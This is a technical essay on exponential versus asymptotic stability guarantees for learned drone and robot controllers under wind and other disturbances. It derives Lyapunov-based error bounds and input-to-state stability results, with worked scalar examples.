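# Exponential and asymptotic stability as guarantees for learned controllers under environmental uncertainty

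## What the two guarantees promise

A controller is a rule that determines a physical system's action from its current state. Control engineers traditionally derived such rules by hand from equations of motion. For a learned controller, a training algorithm instead adjusts the parameters of a function, usually a neural network, until the system behaves well on recorded data or in simulation. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour from states the system never visited or in weather that was never simulated. Stability theory can provide part of that guarantee by proof.

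The theory goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. Two of its guarantees recur in work on learned controllers. If a target is asymptotically stable, a system that starts near it stays near it and eventually converges to it. If the target is exponentially stable, the system's distance from it also shrinks at least as fast as a stated exponential. For many systems, the two guarantees are equivalent close to the target. When they differ, an exponentially stable system can take five seconds to get as close to the target as a merely asymptotically stable one gets in eighty minutes.

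### A drone in the wind

Suppose a drone has to hover over a marked point. Its state x consists of its position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and its action u is a set of motor commands. Physics determines the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u). Control engineers call a function π that turns the measured state into an action a controller. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect reward, call it a policy. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat the two words as synonyms. They find that reinforcement learning researchers usually draw the next state from a probability distribution, while control engineers write a deterministic map and add a disturbance. We follow the control convention here and use "policy" to mean the learned controller.

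Substituting the policy u = π(x) into the drone's dynamics gives the closed loop ẋ = f(x, π(x)), a single system of drone and policy with no free input. Stability guarantees apply to the closed loop rather than to the policy alone, because a policy that holds one drone steady may well crash a heavier one.

An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays if nothing disturbs it, so f(x, π(x)) = 0. In still air, the drone's equilibrium is level hover over the mark. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) explains that in wind, a hovering multirotor must tilt against the air flow to hold its position. Suppose the policy commands a horizontal acceleration of −2e − 2v, where e is the position error in metres and v is the velocity in metres per second, and a steady wind adds an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The two accelerations cancel when the drone is at rest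 at e = 0.25, so it hovers 25 centimetres downwind of the mark for as long as the wind blows. A sound stability proof may apply to this equilibrium, even though the drone is meant to hover over the mark.

The simulated drone in *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) has a hand-designed position loop that leaves a steady offset in wind. The researchers added a small neural network that makes bounded corrections, which cut the offset by 43.9% in a wind of 1.5 m/s and by 47.9% at 3.9 m/s, a stronger wind than the 3.0 m/s maximum used in training. They had yet to test it in gusts or real flights.

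A disturbance is any influence missing from the model, such as wind, friction, or an error in the drone's assumed mass. Its size is at most d̄. The definitions below assume d̄ = 0 and shift the coordinates so that the desired equilibrium is at x = 0.

Often the drone must follow a reference, a path over time, instead of holding a point. The university lecture slides *Nonlinear Systems and Control* (Schuster, 2024) reduce this to the same problem by subtracting the reference from the state. The difference, called the error, has an equilibrium at zero if the reference is feasible, meaning that some control input makes the drone follow it exactly. However, the closed loop for the error now depends on time as well as on the state.

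### From staying near to arriving on time

The weakest useful property is plain stability. The equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a starting distance δ > 0 such that a closed loop starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. Schuster describes this as a challenge and an answer. A customer demands that the drone never stray more than a metre from the mark, and the engineer has to reply with a starting distance, perhaps 20 centimetres, that ensures this. Stability does not require convergence, so the drone may still circle the mark forever.

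Asymptotic stability requires that the equilibrium is stable and that every path starting close enough to it converges to it over time. Neither condition implies the other. In some systems, every nearby path ends at the equilibrium, yet some paths that start arbitrarily close to it first move a fixed distance away. A drone with such dynamics, nudged by a millimetre, might swing out ten metres before returning.

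One inequality can express both halves:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t)

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium. The function β is zero when the starting distance is zero, grows with the starting distance and, for any fixed start, falls to zero as t increases. Control theorists call such a function "class KL". The bound limits how far the state can stray early on and forces it to converge eventually. LaValle (2020) points out in *Asymptotic stability* that asymptotic stability implies nothing about how long convergence takes. For example, β(r, t) = r/ln(e + t), where e is the base of the natural logarithm, is a class KL function. A drone whose error exactly followed this bound would halve its error in under five seconds but need about 10⁴³ seconds to reduce it to one per cent of its starting value.

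Exponential stability fixes the form of the fading:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ K · e^(−αt) · ‖x(0)‖

The decay rate α > 0 sets how fast the bound falls, and the overshoot factor K ≥ 1 limits how much the error can grow first. Under this bound, the drone is guaranteed to be within a tolerance r after ln(K‖x(0)‖/r)/α seconds. Making r ten times smaller adds about 2.3/α seconds.

The hovering drone shows why the bound needs K. With the policy above and no wind, the position error obeys ë = −2e − 2ė, and the smallest K that works for α = 1 per second is about 2.62. Distance here combines position and velocity. A drone that starts at rest half a metre from the mark must pick up speed to return, so its combined distance rises before it falls. The bound puts it within 0.01 of the equilibrium after ln(2.62 × 50) ≈ 4.9 seconds.

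Neither property guarantees that the drone will reach its goal exactly in finite time. LaValle therefore suggests treating the goal as reached once the state enters a small ball around it. Asymptotic stability ensures that this happens in finite time, but calculating a time by which it will happen requires a convergence bound with known constants.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A local guarantee covers starting states "close enough" to the target without specifying the distance, which may be as small as a millimetre. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. When that region is the whole state space, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. It is then the only equilibrium, because a system that started at another one would stay there. Global exponential stability also requires that the same K and α work for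 every starting state.

For a real drone, the range of starting states a guarantee covers matters more than whether the guarantee is exponential or asymptotic. *Control of Complex Maneuvers for a Quadrotor UAV* (2010) gives a hand-designed attitude controller with an exponential guarantee. The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the initial attitude error be less than 180°, which excludes only orientations exactly 180° from the desired one.

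When the closed loop depends explicitly on time, as it does with a moving reference, the speed of convergence can depend on the starting time. For example, in ẋ = −x/(1 + t), the feedback weakens over time. Every path converges to zero, but a path that starts at time 0 halves its error in one time unit, while a path that starts at time 1,000 takes 1,001 units. Asymptotic stability is uniform when the same convergence bound holds for every starting time, so this system is not uniformly asymptotically stable. Exponential stability is always uniform because K and α are constants that do not depend on the starting time. If the closed loop does not depend explicitly on time, asymptotic stability is also uniform.

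### Proving it without solving the equations

Closed loops that contain a neural network rarely have explicit solutions. Lyapunov's method doesn't require one. It uses an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increasing along the closed loop's trajectories. The last condition can be checked at each state, because the rate of change V̇ is the dot product of the gradient of V and the closed-loop velocity f(x, π(x)).

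If V̇ ≤ 0 around the equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable, because a path that starts inside a small level set of V cannot leave it. If V̇ < 0 everywhere around the equilibrium except at the equilibrium itself, it is asymptotically stable. V decreases and cannot go below zero, so it converges to some level c. If c were positive, the path would stay at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium, where V decreases at some minimum rate γ > 0, and V would eventually become negative. This is impossible, so c = 0 and the path converges to the equilibrium. The proof gives no convergence rate, because it works for any γ > 0, however small, and γ may shrink to zero as c does.

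To keep the speed, the decrease has to be proportional to V itself. The standard theorem, which Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, also take as their starting point for learned controllers, asks for positive constants k₁, k₂, k₃ and a such that

k₁‖x‖^a ≤ V(x) ≤ k₂‖x‖^a and V̇ ≤ −k₃‖x‖^a

The upper bound on V turns the decrease condition into V̇ ≤ −(k₃/k₂)V, so V falls at least as fast as e^(−(k₃/k₂)t). The lower bound converts this into a bound on distance, which gives exponential stability with K = (k₂/k₁)^(1/a) and α = k₃/(a·k₂). Schuster's derivation omits the a from the exponent, which doubles the rate in the usual case of a = 2. Both bounds on V must use the same power of ‖x‖. If the upper bound were proportional to ‖x‖² and the lower bound to ‖x‖⁴, the error would still decay exponentially in time, but its bound would scale with the square root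 of the starting distance, so no single K would work for all small starting distances.

Many papers on learned controllers use the condition V̇ ≤ −cV directly, together with the two bounds on V. The rate is then α = c/a.

The drone's mechanical energy, ½v² + e², changes at the rate −2v². This rate is zero whenever the drone is momentarily at rest, even a metre from the mark, so by the theorem above the energy proves only stability. A refinement of the theorem, LaSalle's principle, proves asymptotic stability from the same energy because the drone cannot remain at rest away from the mark. Adding a cross term gives V = 2e² + 2ev + v², for which V̇ = −2V exactly. This function proves α = 1 and K ≈ 2.62. Another valid choice, V = 1.25e² + 0.5ev + 0.375v², proves only α ≈ 0.38 for the same drone. A proved rate is a lower bound on how fast the drone converges, and it depends on the choice of V.

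The entire domain is not generally a region of attraction, although Dawson and colleagues state the theorem that way. V can decrease along a path that leaves the domain, after which the conditions no longer apply. A level set of V that lies wholly inside the domain can safely be claimed as a region of attraction. For a global result, V must also grow without limit as the distance does.

### Two equations side by side

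The difference between exponential and asymptotic stability appears even in one dimension. Starting from x = 1, ẋ = −x has the solution x(t) = e^(−t), and ẋ = −x³ has the solution x(t) = 1/√(1 + 2t). With V = x², the linear equation gives V̇ = −2V, so V decreases at a rate proportional to itself. The cubic equation gives V̇ = −2V², which is negative away from zero, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. But its rate of decrease relative to V is 2V, which vanishes as the state approaches zero.

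| Error falls from 1 to | Time for ẋ = −x | Time for ẋ = −x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | about 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | about 500,000 |

Each further decimal place takes the linear system another 2.3 time units, while the total time for the cubic system grows about a hundredfold. No choice of K and α gives the cubic system an exponential bound, because e^(αt)/√(1 + 2t) grows without bound for any positive α.

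The cubic system is slower than the linear one only when the error is small. From x = 10 it reaches 1 in about half a time unit, against 2.3 for the linear system, because it corrects large errors much more strongly. A learned policy could behave the same way if its training objective barely penalised errors of a few centimetres.

### When the two notions coincide

Cubic behaviour at the target is an exception, as linearisation shows. If the closed loop is smooth, then close to the equilibrium it behaves almost like a linear system ẋ = Ax, where the matrix A contains the slopes of f(x, π(x)) at that point. The real part of each eigenvalue of A is the rate at which one mode of motion grows or, if negative, decays. For a linear system with fixed A, asymptotic and exponential stability are equivalent, and both hold exactly when all eigenvalues have negative real parts. Schuster's slides give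 the same condition for exponential stability in smooth nonlinear systems: the equilibrium is exponentially stable if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The condition still applies because the neglected terms shrink faster than the linear ones near the target.

For the drone, the eigenvalues are −1 ± i, so α = 1. For ẋ = −x³, the eigenvalue is the slope at zero, which is 0, so we can rule out exponential stability without solving the equation. A positive real part would make the equilibrium unstable, so a smooth closed loop can be asymptotically but not exponentially stable only in the degenerate case where some eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero. For a policy that acts at fixed time steps, the test is whether every eigenvalue of the step-to-step map has magnitude below one. Networks built from piecewise-linear units need separate treatment if a kink falls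 on the equilibrium, because A does not exist there.

Exact degeneracy is rare, but near-degeneracy slows convergence nearly as much. The system ẋ = −0.001x − x³ is exponentially stable with a local decay rate of 0.001, but it takes about 1,200 time units to go from 1 to 0.01. A guarantee of exponential stability that doesn't specify the decay rate α is therefore little stronger than a guarantee of asymptotic stability.

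The two notions also differ far from the target. Suppose the drone flies home at a steady 1 m/s whenever it is more than a metre away, and follows ẋ = −x inside that metre. Its linearisation at the target is exponentially stable with α = 1, and it returns from any distance, so it is globally asymptotically stable. It is not globally exponentially stable, because the time needed to halve the error grows with the distance. An exponential bound does exist over a limited region. For starts up to 10 metres away, one can keep α = 1 with K ≈ 810, which only bounds the error at about eight kilometres initially, or take K = 1 with α = 0.1. A claim of exponential stability over a large region therefore needs to state both constants and the region.

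When a moving reference makes A change with time, its eigenvalues at each instant are not a reliable test of stability. Schuster's slides give a two-dimensional example whose eigenvalues have a constant real part of −0.25, yet some of its solutions grow like e^(0.5t).

### Why reinforcement learning gives neither by default

Standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, and this objective does not require any V to fall along every path. In the classical case of a linear system with quadratic costs and no discounting, Vernade and colleagues show that the optimal cost-to-go (the total future cost from a given state) is a Lyapunov function, since it drops at each step by exactly the cost of that step. With discounting, the optimal feedback may leave the closed loop unstable even when the system is linear and some other feedback would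 stabilise it, according to *Discounted LQR* (2025). When a policy is learned from samples, the usual finite-sample results bound the reward but do not address stability, as *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) observes. The reward may also ignore parts of the state. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured how quickly nearby runs of trained policies separate, using an exponent that would be negative near an exponentially stable equilibrium. A simulated humanoid trained only to stand earned a high reward but had an exponent of +0.065. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) prove local exponential stability for the optimal policy when the reward contains a known Lyapunov function. Their analysis does not cover the limits of the neural network or the random actions used in training.

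## How the decay rate limits the effect of a disturbance

The hovering drone from the previous section settled 25 centimetres from its target in a steady wind. The definitions of asymptotic and exponential stability both assume still air, so neither directly limits that offset. When a quadratic Lyapunov function proves exponential stability, a short calculation from K, α and the disturbance bound d̄ gives a radius within which the error eventually stays. For asymptotic stability, a similar argument shows that such a radius exists if the wind is weak enough, but it rarely gives the radius's value.

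With a disturbance, the closed loop becomes

ẋ = f(x, π(x)) + d(t), where ‖d(t)‖ ≤ d̄

The disturbance may be constant, gusty or chosen by an adversary, as long as its size never exceeds d̄. Any difference between the policy a researcher analysed and the policy a network learned enters the equation in the same place as the disturbance, so the same calculation recurs throughout the literature on learned controllers.

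### From the Lyapunov inequality to the error ball

Let V = xᵀPx be a quadratic Lyapunov function, where P is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between two positive constants k₁ and k₂. Then k₁‖x‖² ≤ V ≤ k₂‖x‖². If V̇ ≤ −2αV in still air, then by the theorem in the previous section the equilibrium is exponentially stable with rate α and overshoot factor K = √(k₂/k₁).

The disturbance changes the velocity of the state by d, so it changes V̇ by the dot product of d and the gradient of V, which is 2xᵀPd. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives xᵀPd ≤ √(xᵀPx) · √(dᵀPd), and the right-hand side is at most √V · √k₂ · d̄. Hence

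V̇ ≤ −2αV + 2√k₂ · d̄ · √V

The square root suggests working with W = √V, which behaves like a distance where V behaves like a squared distance. Since Ẇ = V̇/(2√V) away from the equilibrium,

Ẇ ≤ −αW + √k₂ · d̄

The restoring term grows in proportion to W, while the disturbance term has a fixed maximum. The restoring term is therefore larger far from the target, and it equals the disturbance term's maximum at W = √k₂ · d̄/α.

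To get from this inequality to a bound on W at each time, control theorists use the comparison lemma. If a function v satisfies v̇ ≤ −γv + c with γ > 0, then

v(t) ≤ v(0) · e^(−γt) + (c/γ)(1 − e^(−γt))

To prove it, multiply the inequality by e^(γt). The left-hand side and the γv term combine into the derivative of e^(γt)·v, which is therefore at most c·e^(γt). Integrating from 0 to t and dividing by e^(γt) gives the result. With v = W, γ = α and c = √k₂ · d̄, the lemma bounds W. Two further facts, W(0) ≤ √k₂ · ‖x(0)‖ and ‖x(t)‖ ≤ W(t)/√k₁, turn this into a bound on distance:

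‖x(t)‖ ≤ K · e^(−αt) · ‖x(0)‖ + (K · d̄/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

The first term is the guarantee for still air. The second starts at zero and rises towards K·d̄/α, so the state converges to a ball of that radius around the target. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) derives the same radius for a contraction metric, in which the matrix P may vary with the state. *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric* (Sun, Jha and Fan, 2020) states it for a neural network controller trained together with its metric.

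For the scalar system ẋ = −αx + d, K is 1 and a constant disturbance of size d̄ holds the state at d̄/α, so the radius is exact. When V is not quadratic, the derivation also needs a bound on the gradient of V, because a disturbance can raise V quickly wherever V is steep. If ‖∇V‖ ≤ k₄‖x‖ and k₁‖x‖² ≤ V ≤ k₂‖x‖², the radius becomes k₄·d̄/(2k₁·α). For a quadratic V, where k₄ = 2k₂, this looser formula gives K²·d̄/α instead of K·d̄/α because it does not use the particular shape of V.

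The calculation also requires V̇ ≤ −2αV to hold everywhere the disturbed path goes. If a designer has proved it only within a distance r of the target, the path must stay in that region. It will if it starts less than r/K from the target and d̄ is less than αr/K. When r is small, an ordinary wind may exceed the limit on d̄, and exponential stability in the region then no longer guarantees a bound on the wind's effect.

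### How close the bound comes for the drone

For the drone, the Lyapunov function V = 2e² + 2ev + v² gave K ≈ 2.62 and α = 1. If wind adds an acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s², the state is therefore guaranteed to converge to a ball of radius 1.31. In a steady wind of that strength, the drone rests with a position error of 0.25 metres. If the wind reverses every π seconds, the most damaging pattern for this drone, the position error reaches about 0.27 metres.

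Much of the gap arises because the general formula covers disturbances that push on any component of the state, in the worst possible combination. Wind changes only the drone's velocity. We can use this by writing V as e² + (e + v)². Then V̇ = −2V + 2(e + v)d, and since |e + v| ≤ √V, the same steps show that √V ends at or below 0.5. The position error can't exceed √V, so the drone ends within half a metre of the mark. This bound is still about twice the true worst case, but far better than 1.31.

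The bound also depends on the choice of Lyapunov function. The alternative function from the previous section has a smaller overshoot factor, about 2.07, but its proven decay rate is only 0.38, so its ball has radius 2.72, twice as large for the same drone in the same wind. The radius is proportional to K/α for a given disturbance, so a designer who raises α by accepting a much larger K may gain nothing. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe a method that searches for the metric with the smallest bound on the final error rather than the fastest decay rate.

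White noise, a common model of turbulence, has no largest value, so no ball is certain to contain the error. Tsukamoto and colleagues instead bound the average squared error by the sum of a term that fades like e^(−2αt) and a remainder proportional to K²/α. Once the first term fades, the bound on the typical error is proportional to K/√α, so quadrupling the decay rate α halves it. With a bounded disturbance, the same change would cut the radius of the ball to a quarter. Their theorem requires a stricter decrease condition when the metric varies with the state.

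### Disturbances that vanish at the target

Some disturbances shrink as the state approaches the target. If the drone's motors deliver 10% less acceleration than the policy commands, the missing acceleration is 0.1 × (2e + 2v), which is zero when the drone is at rest at the target. A disturbance of this kind satisfies ‖d‖ ≤ ρ‖x‖ for some constant ρ.

Substituting ρ‖x‖ for d̄ in the inequality for W, and using ‖x‖ ≤ W/√k₁, gives

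Ẇ ≤ −(α − Kρ)W

If ρ is smaller than α/K, the target remains exponentially stable with the same K and the reduced rate α − Kρ. The drone still converges to the mark itself rather than to an error ball around it.

For the weak motors, ρ is 0.2√2 ≈ 0.28, and the guaranteed rate falls from 1 to 0.26, while the true rate falls only to 0.9. The proof fails once the motors lose more than about 13.5 per cent of their commanded acceleration, although this drone would return to its mark with any loss below 100 per cent. As with the error ball, the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

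The two kinds of disturbance often occur together. With ‖d‖ ≤ ρ‖x‖ + d̄, the radius becomes K·d̄/(α − Kρ). For weak motors combined with a wind disturbance of 0.5 m/s², the guaranteed radius is about 5, while the true offset in a steady wind is 28 centimetres.

Asymptotic stability alone can be lost under an error proportional to the state, however small. The system ẋ = −x³ converges to zero from everywhere. Adding a disturbance ρx, for any ρ > 0, gives ẋ = ρx − x³, whose state moves away from zero and settles at √ρ or −√ρ. An error of one per cent, ρ = 0.01, moves the resting point to 0.1 or −0.1. The state stays near the target, so the harm may be tolerable, but the target has become unstable. An exponentially stable system remains stable if the proportional error is smaller than its margin, α/K.

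### The bound with constants used in training

The drone's constants came from a four-line calculation on a linear system, but researchers who train neural networks have to choose K and α in advance. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, use a reward defined by a learned contraction metric to train policies that make simulated cars, drones and real robots follow paths. They set a target rate of 0.5 and aim to keep the metric's eigenvalues between 0.1 and 10, using the same three values as Sun and colleagues, from whom they adopted them.

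Substituting these eigenvalues for k₁ and k₂ gives K = √(10/0.1) = 10, so the radius of the ball is 10·d̄/0.5 = 20·d̄. With time in seconds and distance in metres, a wind that adds 0.5 m/s² gives a ball of radius 10. This guarantee would allow a drone meant to hover over a mark to drift up to 10 metres from it.

The bound also allows a large transient, in which a drone that starts half a metre from its target could first move five metres away. In still air, the bound takes ln(10)/0.5 ≈ 4.6 seconds to fall back to the starting distance. The margin for disturbances that vanish at the target is α/K = 0.05, which for a policy with the hovering drone's gains would cover a motor shortfall of less than two per cent. If the decrease condition held only within a metre of the target, the drone would have to start within ten centimetres of it and d̄ would have to stay below 0.05.

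K = 10 is the largest overshoot factor that the intended eigenvalue range allows. A network whose metric had eigenvalues between 1 and 4 would have K = 2 and a ball of radius 4·d̄. The intended range isn't guaranteed, however. Cho and colleagues add 0.1 to the eigenvalues of each metric that the network generates, but they only penalise eigenvalues above 10 during training, which doesn't rule out violations. The decrease condition isn't guaranteed either. Sun and colleagues observed that their controllers tracked well in simulation even where the condition failed at some states, but the bound doesn't apply in those cases.

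Their simulations suggest how loose the bound of 20·d̄ is. For each system, they fitted a curve of the form K·e^(−αt) to the tracking errors. The fitted rate α was 1.08 and the overshoot K was 3.63 for the controller of a nine-dimensional quadrotor, compared with 0.45 and 3.11 for that of a Segway. If these constants held for every pair of paths, the balls would have radii of about 3.4·d̄ and 7·d̄. For a Segway policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the fitted constants were 0.17 and 8.12, which would give a radius of 48·d̄. The fits come from a finite sample of simulated runs, so they are estimates and do not prove any radius.

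A policy that runs on a computer acts in steps, which hardly changes the result. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that if the distance in the metric is multiplied by a factor a < 1 at each step, and the disturbance moves the state by at most d̄ₛ per step, the radius is K·d̄ₛ/(1 − a). Cho and colleagues ran their wheeled robot at ten steps per second. At a decay rate of 0.5, a is e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951 and d̄ₛ is about 0.1·d̄, so with K = 10 the radius is about 20.5·d̄.

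### What asymptotic stability gives

Suppose now that the target is asymptotically stable, uniformly in the starting time, but nobody has established a rate. A theorem that runs in the opposite direction to Lyapunov's then supplies a Lyapunov function. For smooth systems there is a V with

w₁(‖x‖) ≤ V ≤ w₂(‖x‖) and V̇ ≤ −w₃(‖x‖)

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are zero at zero and increase with distance. They replace the powers k₁‖x‖^a, k₂‖x‖^a and k₃‖x‖^a of the exponential case.

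Within a region of radius r, V has some steepest slope L, so a disturbance adds at most L·d̄ to V̇. V therefore decreases wherever w₃(‖x‖) > L·d̄. The path enters the smallest level set of V that contains the remaining states, and its error ends no larger than

w₁⁻¹(w₂(w₃⁻¹(L·d̄)))

provided that this radius is less than r. It shrinks to zero as d̄ does, so a uniformly asymptotically stable target does tolerate persistent disturbances, as long as they are small enough.

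It is hard to find out how small the disturbance must be. The theorem constructs V from the solutions of the closed loop, and nobody can write those down for a neural network policy. An engineer then knows that some wind speed is safe, but not whether it is ten metres per second or a millimetre per second. If someone finds explicit functions, the formula works as well as the one for exponential stability. For ẋ = −x³ + d with V = x², V̇ = −2x⁴ + 2xd, which is negative whenever |x| exceeds the cube root of d̄. Tsukamoto and colleagues give this extra work as a reason for building on exponential stability, since robustness analysis is "more involved" when a system is only uniformly asymptotically stable.

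### Input-to-state stability

The control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced a property in 1989 that makes tolerance of disturbances part of the definition. A system is input-to-state stable if there are a class KL function β and an increasing function g, with g(0) = 0, such that for every starting state and every bounded disturbance

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + g(sup ‖d‖)

The term sup ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance has reached so far, and the gain g converts the size of the disturbance into a bound on the final error. With no disturbance, the definition reduces to global asymptotic stability. The bound derived above has this form, with β(r, t) = K·e^(−αt)·r and g(s) = K·s/α. Therefore, if a quadratic V satisfies V̇ ≤ −2αV at every state and the disturbance adds a bounded term to ẋ, the closed loop is input-to-state stable with a linear gain. Global exponential stability alone does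 not guarantee input-to-state stability, even for such disturbances. It does if the closed loop is also globally Lipschitz, which means that its velocity changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state.

Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, sets out a test that avoids solving the equations. A system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a smooth function V, positive away from the target and growing without limit, such that

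V̇ ≤ −a(‖x‖) + b(‖d‖)

where a and b are zero at zero and also increase without limit. Wherever a(‖x‖) exceeds 2b(d̄), V decreases at no less than half of the rate a(‖x‖). The state therefore ends in a region whose size depends only on d̄.

The cubic system passes this test with V = x²/2, for which V̇ = −x⁴ + xd. Young's inequality gives |xd| ≤ x⁴/4 + (3/4)|d|^(4/3), so V̇ ≤ (3/4)(|d|^(4/3) − x⁴). The gain is therefore |d|^(1/3), and the bound covers disturbances of any size even though the system does not converge exponentially.

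When one input-to-state stable system disturbs another, the combined system is also input-to-state stable, as Sontag shows. Drone controllers commonly have this structure, with an inner loop that controls tilt and an outer loop that controls position by commanding a tilt. A tilt error of 0.05 radians, about three degrees, produces a horizontal acceleration of roughly 0.49 m/s², which disturbs the position loop as wind would and moves its resting point by about 25 centimetres. If the two loops are only globally asymptotically stable, the combined system may not be, because a finite error in the first loop may drive the second to infinity before the first has settled.

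Some systems cannot be made exponentially stable by any differentiable policy that depends only on the state, such as a network with smooth units. Sontag considers a rotating body, such as a satellite, with two pairs of jets that produce torques about two of its three principal axes. In suitable units, the rotation rate about the third axis obeys ẋ₁ = x₂x₃, where x₂ and x₃ are the rates about the other two. This product is negligible near rest, so the linearisation has a row of zeros, and one eigenvalue is zero under every such policy. Sontag nevertheless gives an explicit feedback under which x₁ behaves like the cubic system once the other errors have faded. The closed loop is globally asymptotically stable, and it is input-to-state stable with respect to errors in the jets.

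### Scalar systems under a constant push

The table shows where each of four scalar systems settles when it starts at zero under a constant disturbance d. Without the disturbance, all four converge to zero from every starting state.

| d | ẋ = −x + d | ẋ = −x³ + d | ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) + d | ẋ = −arctan x + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
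| 1 | 1 | 1 | grows without limit | 1.56 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The linear system has K = 1 and α = 1, and its error equals the disturbance d. The cubic system settles at the cube root of d. For d = 0.001 this is 0.1, a hundred times the linear system's error, because the cubic feedback is very weak near the target. For d = 8 it is 2, a quarter of the linear system's error. If disturbances are larger than 1, requiring exponential stability would therefore lead an engineer to choose the system with the larger error.

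The third system, ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) + d, behaves like the linear one near zero, where its linearisation has slope −1. With d = 0, it is locally exponentially stable with a rate close to 1, and it is also globally asymptotically stable. But its restoring term peaks at a magnitude of 0.5 when |x| = 1 and weakens beyond that. For any constant d above 0.5, ẋ is always at least d − 0.5, so the state grows without bound.

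Weaker disturbances can be dangerous too. At d = 0.4 the system has two resting points, a stable one at 0.5 and an unstable one at 2. A system that starts at 1.9 converges to 0.5, but one that starts at 2.1 never comes back. Without the disturbance, both would converge to zero.

The local form of the error bound gives this threshold exactly. Within a distance r of zero, the restoring term is at least |x|/(1 + r²), so the rate there is α = 1/(1 + r²) with K = 1. The bound then holds for d̄ below αr = r/(1 + r²), which peaks at 0.5 when r = 1. Over larger regions the provable rate falls towards zero, and even without a disturbance the system needs about 3,750 time units to get from 100 to 50. A learned policy whose corrections weaken outside its training data could behave the same way, even if it appeared to converge exponentially in every test near the target.

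The fourth system is Sontag's example. Its restoring term never weakens as the state grows, but it levels off at π/2 ≈ 1.57. A constant disturbance d below this value gives a finite error of tan(d), which is about 14 at d = 1.5. At π/2 and above, the state grows without limit. Motors have a maximum thrust, so real drones resemble this system once the wind is strong enough. The policies of Cho and colleagues pass the tracking error through tanh, which also levels off, so the corrections they add to the reference control are bounded.

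A brief disturbance harms the arctangent system less than a sustained one. The system has a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability, which bounds the error by the disturbance accumulated over time instead of its maximum. A disturbance of size 8 that lasts a tenth of a time unit moves the state by at most 0.8, after which the state returns to zero. If the same disturbance never stops, the state grows without bound.

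The remaining example, ẋ = −x/(1 + t) + d, fails for a different reason. Its feedback is linear in x but fades with time, and its solution is

x(t) = x(0)/(1 + t) + (d/2)(1 + t − 1/(1 + t))

The starting error disappears, but the second term grows like dt/2. With d = 0.01, which moves the linear system by only 0.01, the state exceeds 5 after 1,000 time units and keeps growing. Any nonzero constant d makes the state grow without bound. The undisturbed system is asymptotically stable, but not uniformly, and the argument that small disturbances are tolerated required uniform convergence. An exponential guarantee excludes this failure because its α is the same whenever the disturbance arrives.

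### Disturbances that grow with the state

In all of these examples the disturbance adds a term of fixed maximum size to ẋ. An error in an actuator may instead have an effect that depends on the state, and then even global exponential stability isn't enough. Sontag's example is

ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)u

where u is the disturbance. With u = 0, this is the linear system with K = 1 and α = 1. With u = 1, ẋ = x² − x + 1, which is always positive, and the state goes from zero to infinity in about 2.4 time units. A disturbance that fades to zero can also be fatal. With u = 1/√(2t + 2) and x(0) = √2, the solution is x = √(2t + 2), which grows forever.

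This doesn't contradict the error bound, because the disturbance that enters ẋ is (x² + 1)u, which has no fixed bound d̄. The theorem that exponential stability implies input-to-state stability, which Tsukamoto and colleagues also cite, requires ẋ to be globally Lipschitz in the state and the disturbance together, and the factor x² + 1 violates that condition.

Sontag obtains the example from an ordinary design method. The original system is ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is now the control. The natural policy, u = −2x/(x² + 1), cancels the nonlinearity and leaves ẋ = −x, as exponentially stable as one could wish. An error v in the executed action then enters multiplied by x² + 1. Subtracting a further x from the policy gives

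ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)v

Now the cubic term outgrows x² + 1, so the system is input-to-state stable. With v = 1, the state settles at about 0.57, whereas under the first design it grows without bound. The two policies perform almost identically in still air, since both converge quickly from every state.

### What the rate buys

The cubic system stays bounded under any bounded disturbance although it has no exponential decay rate, while the system ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) has a good local rate but diverges in a moderate wind. Robustness therefore doesn't depend on exponential stability. Over the region where the rate holds, it gives an explicit error bound that is linear in d̄, so doubling the wind doubles the radius. Two constants are enough to compute the bound when a quadratic Lyapunov function or a contraction metric proves the rate.

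For smooth closed loops, the effect of small disturbances has a linear bound only if the target is exponentially stable. If the linearisation at an asymptotically stable target has an eigenvalue with real part zero, a small, persistent disturbance to that mode can produce an error larger than any fixed multiple of the disturbance. In the simplest case, the cubic system ẋ = −x³ + d, the error is 100 times the disturbance at d = 0.001 and 10,000 times at d = 0.000001.

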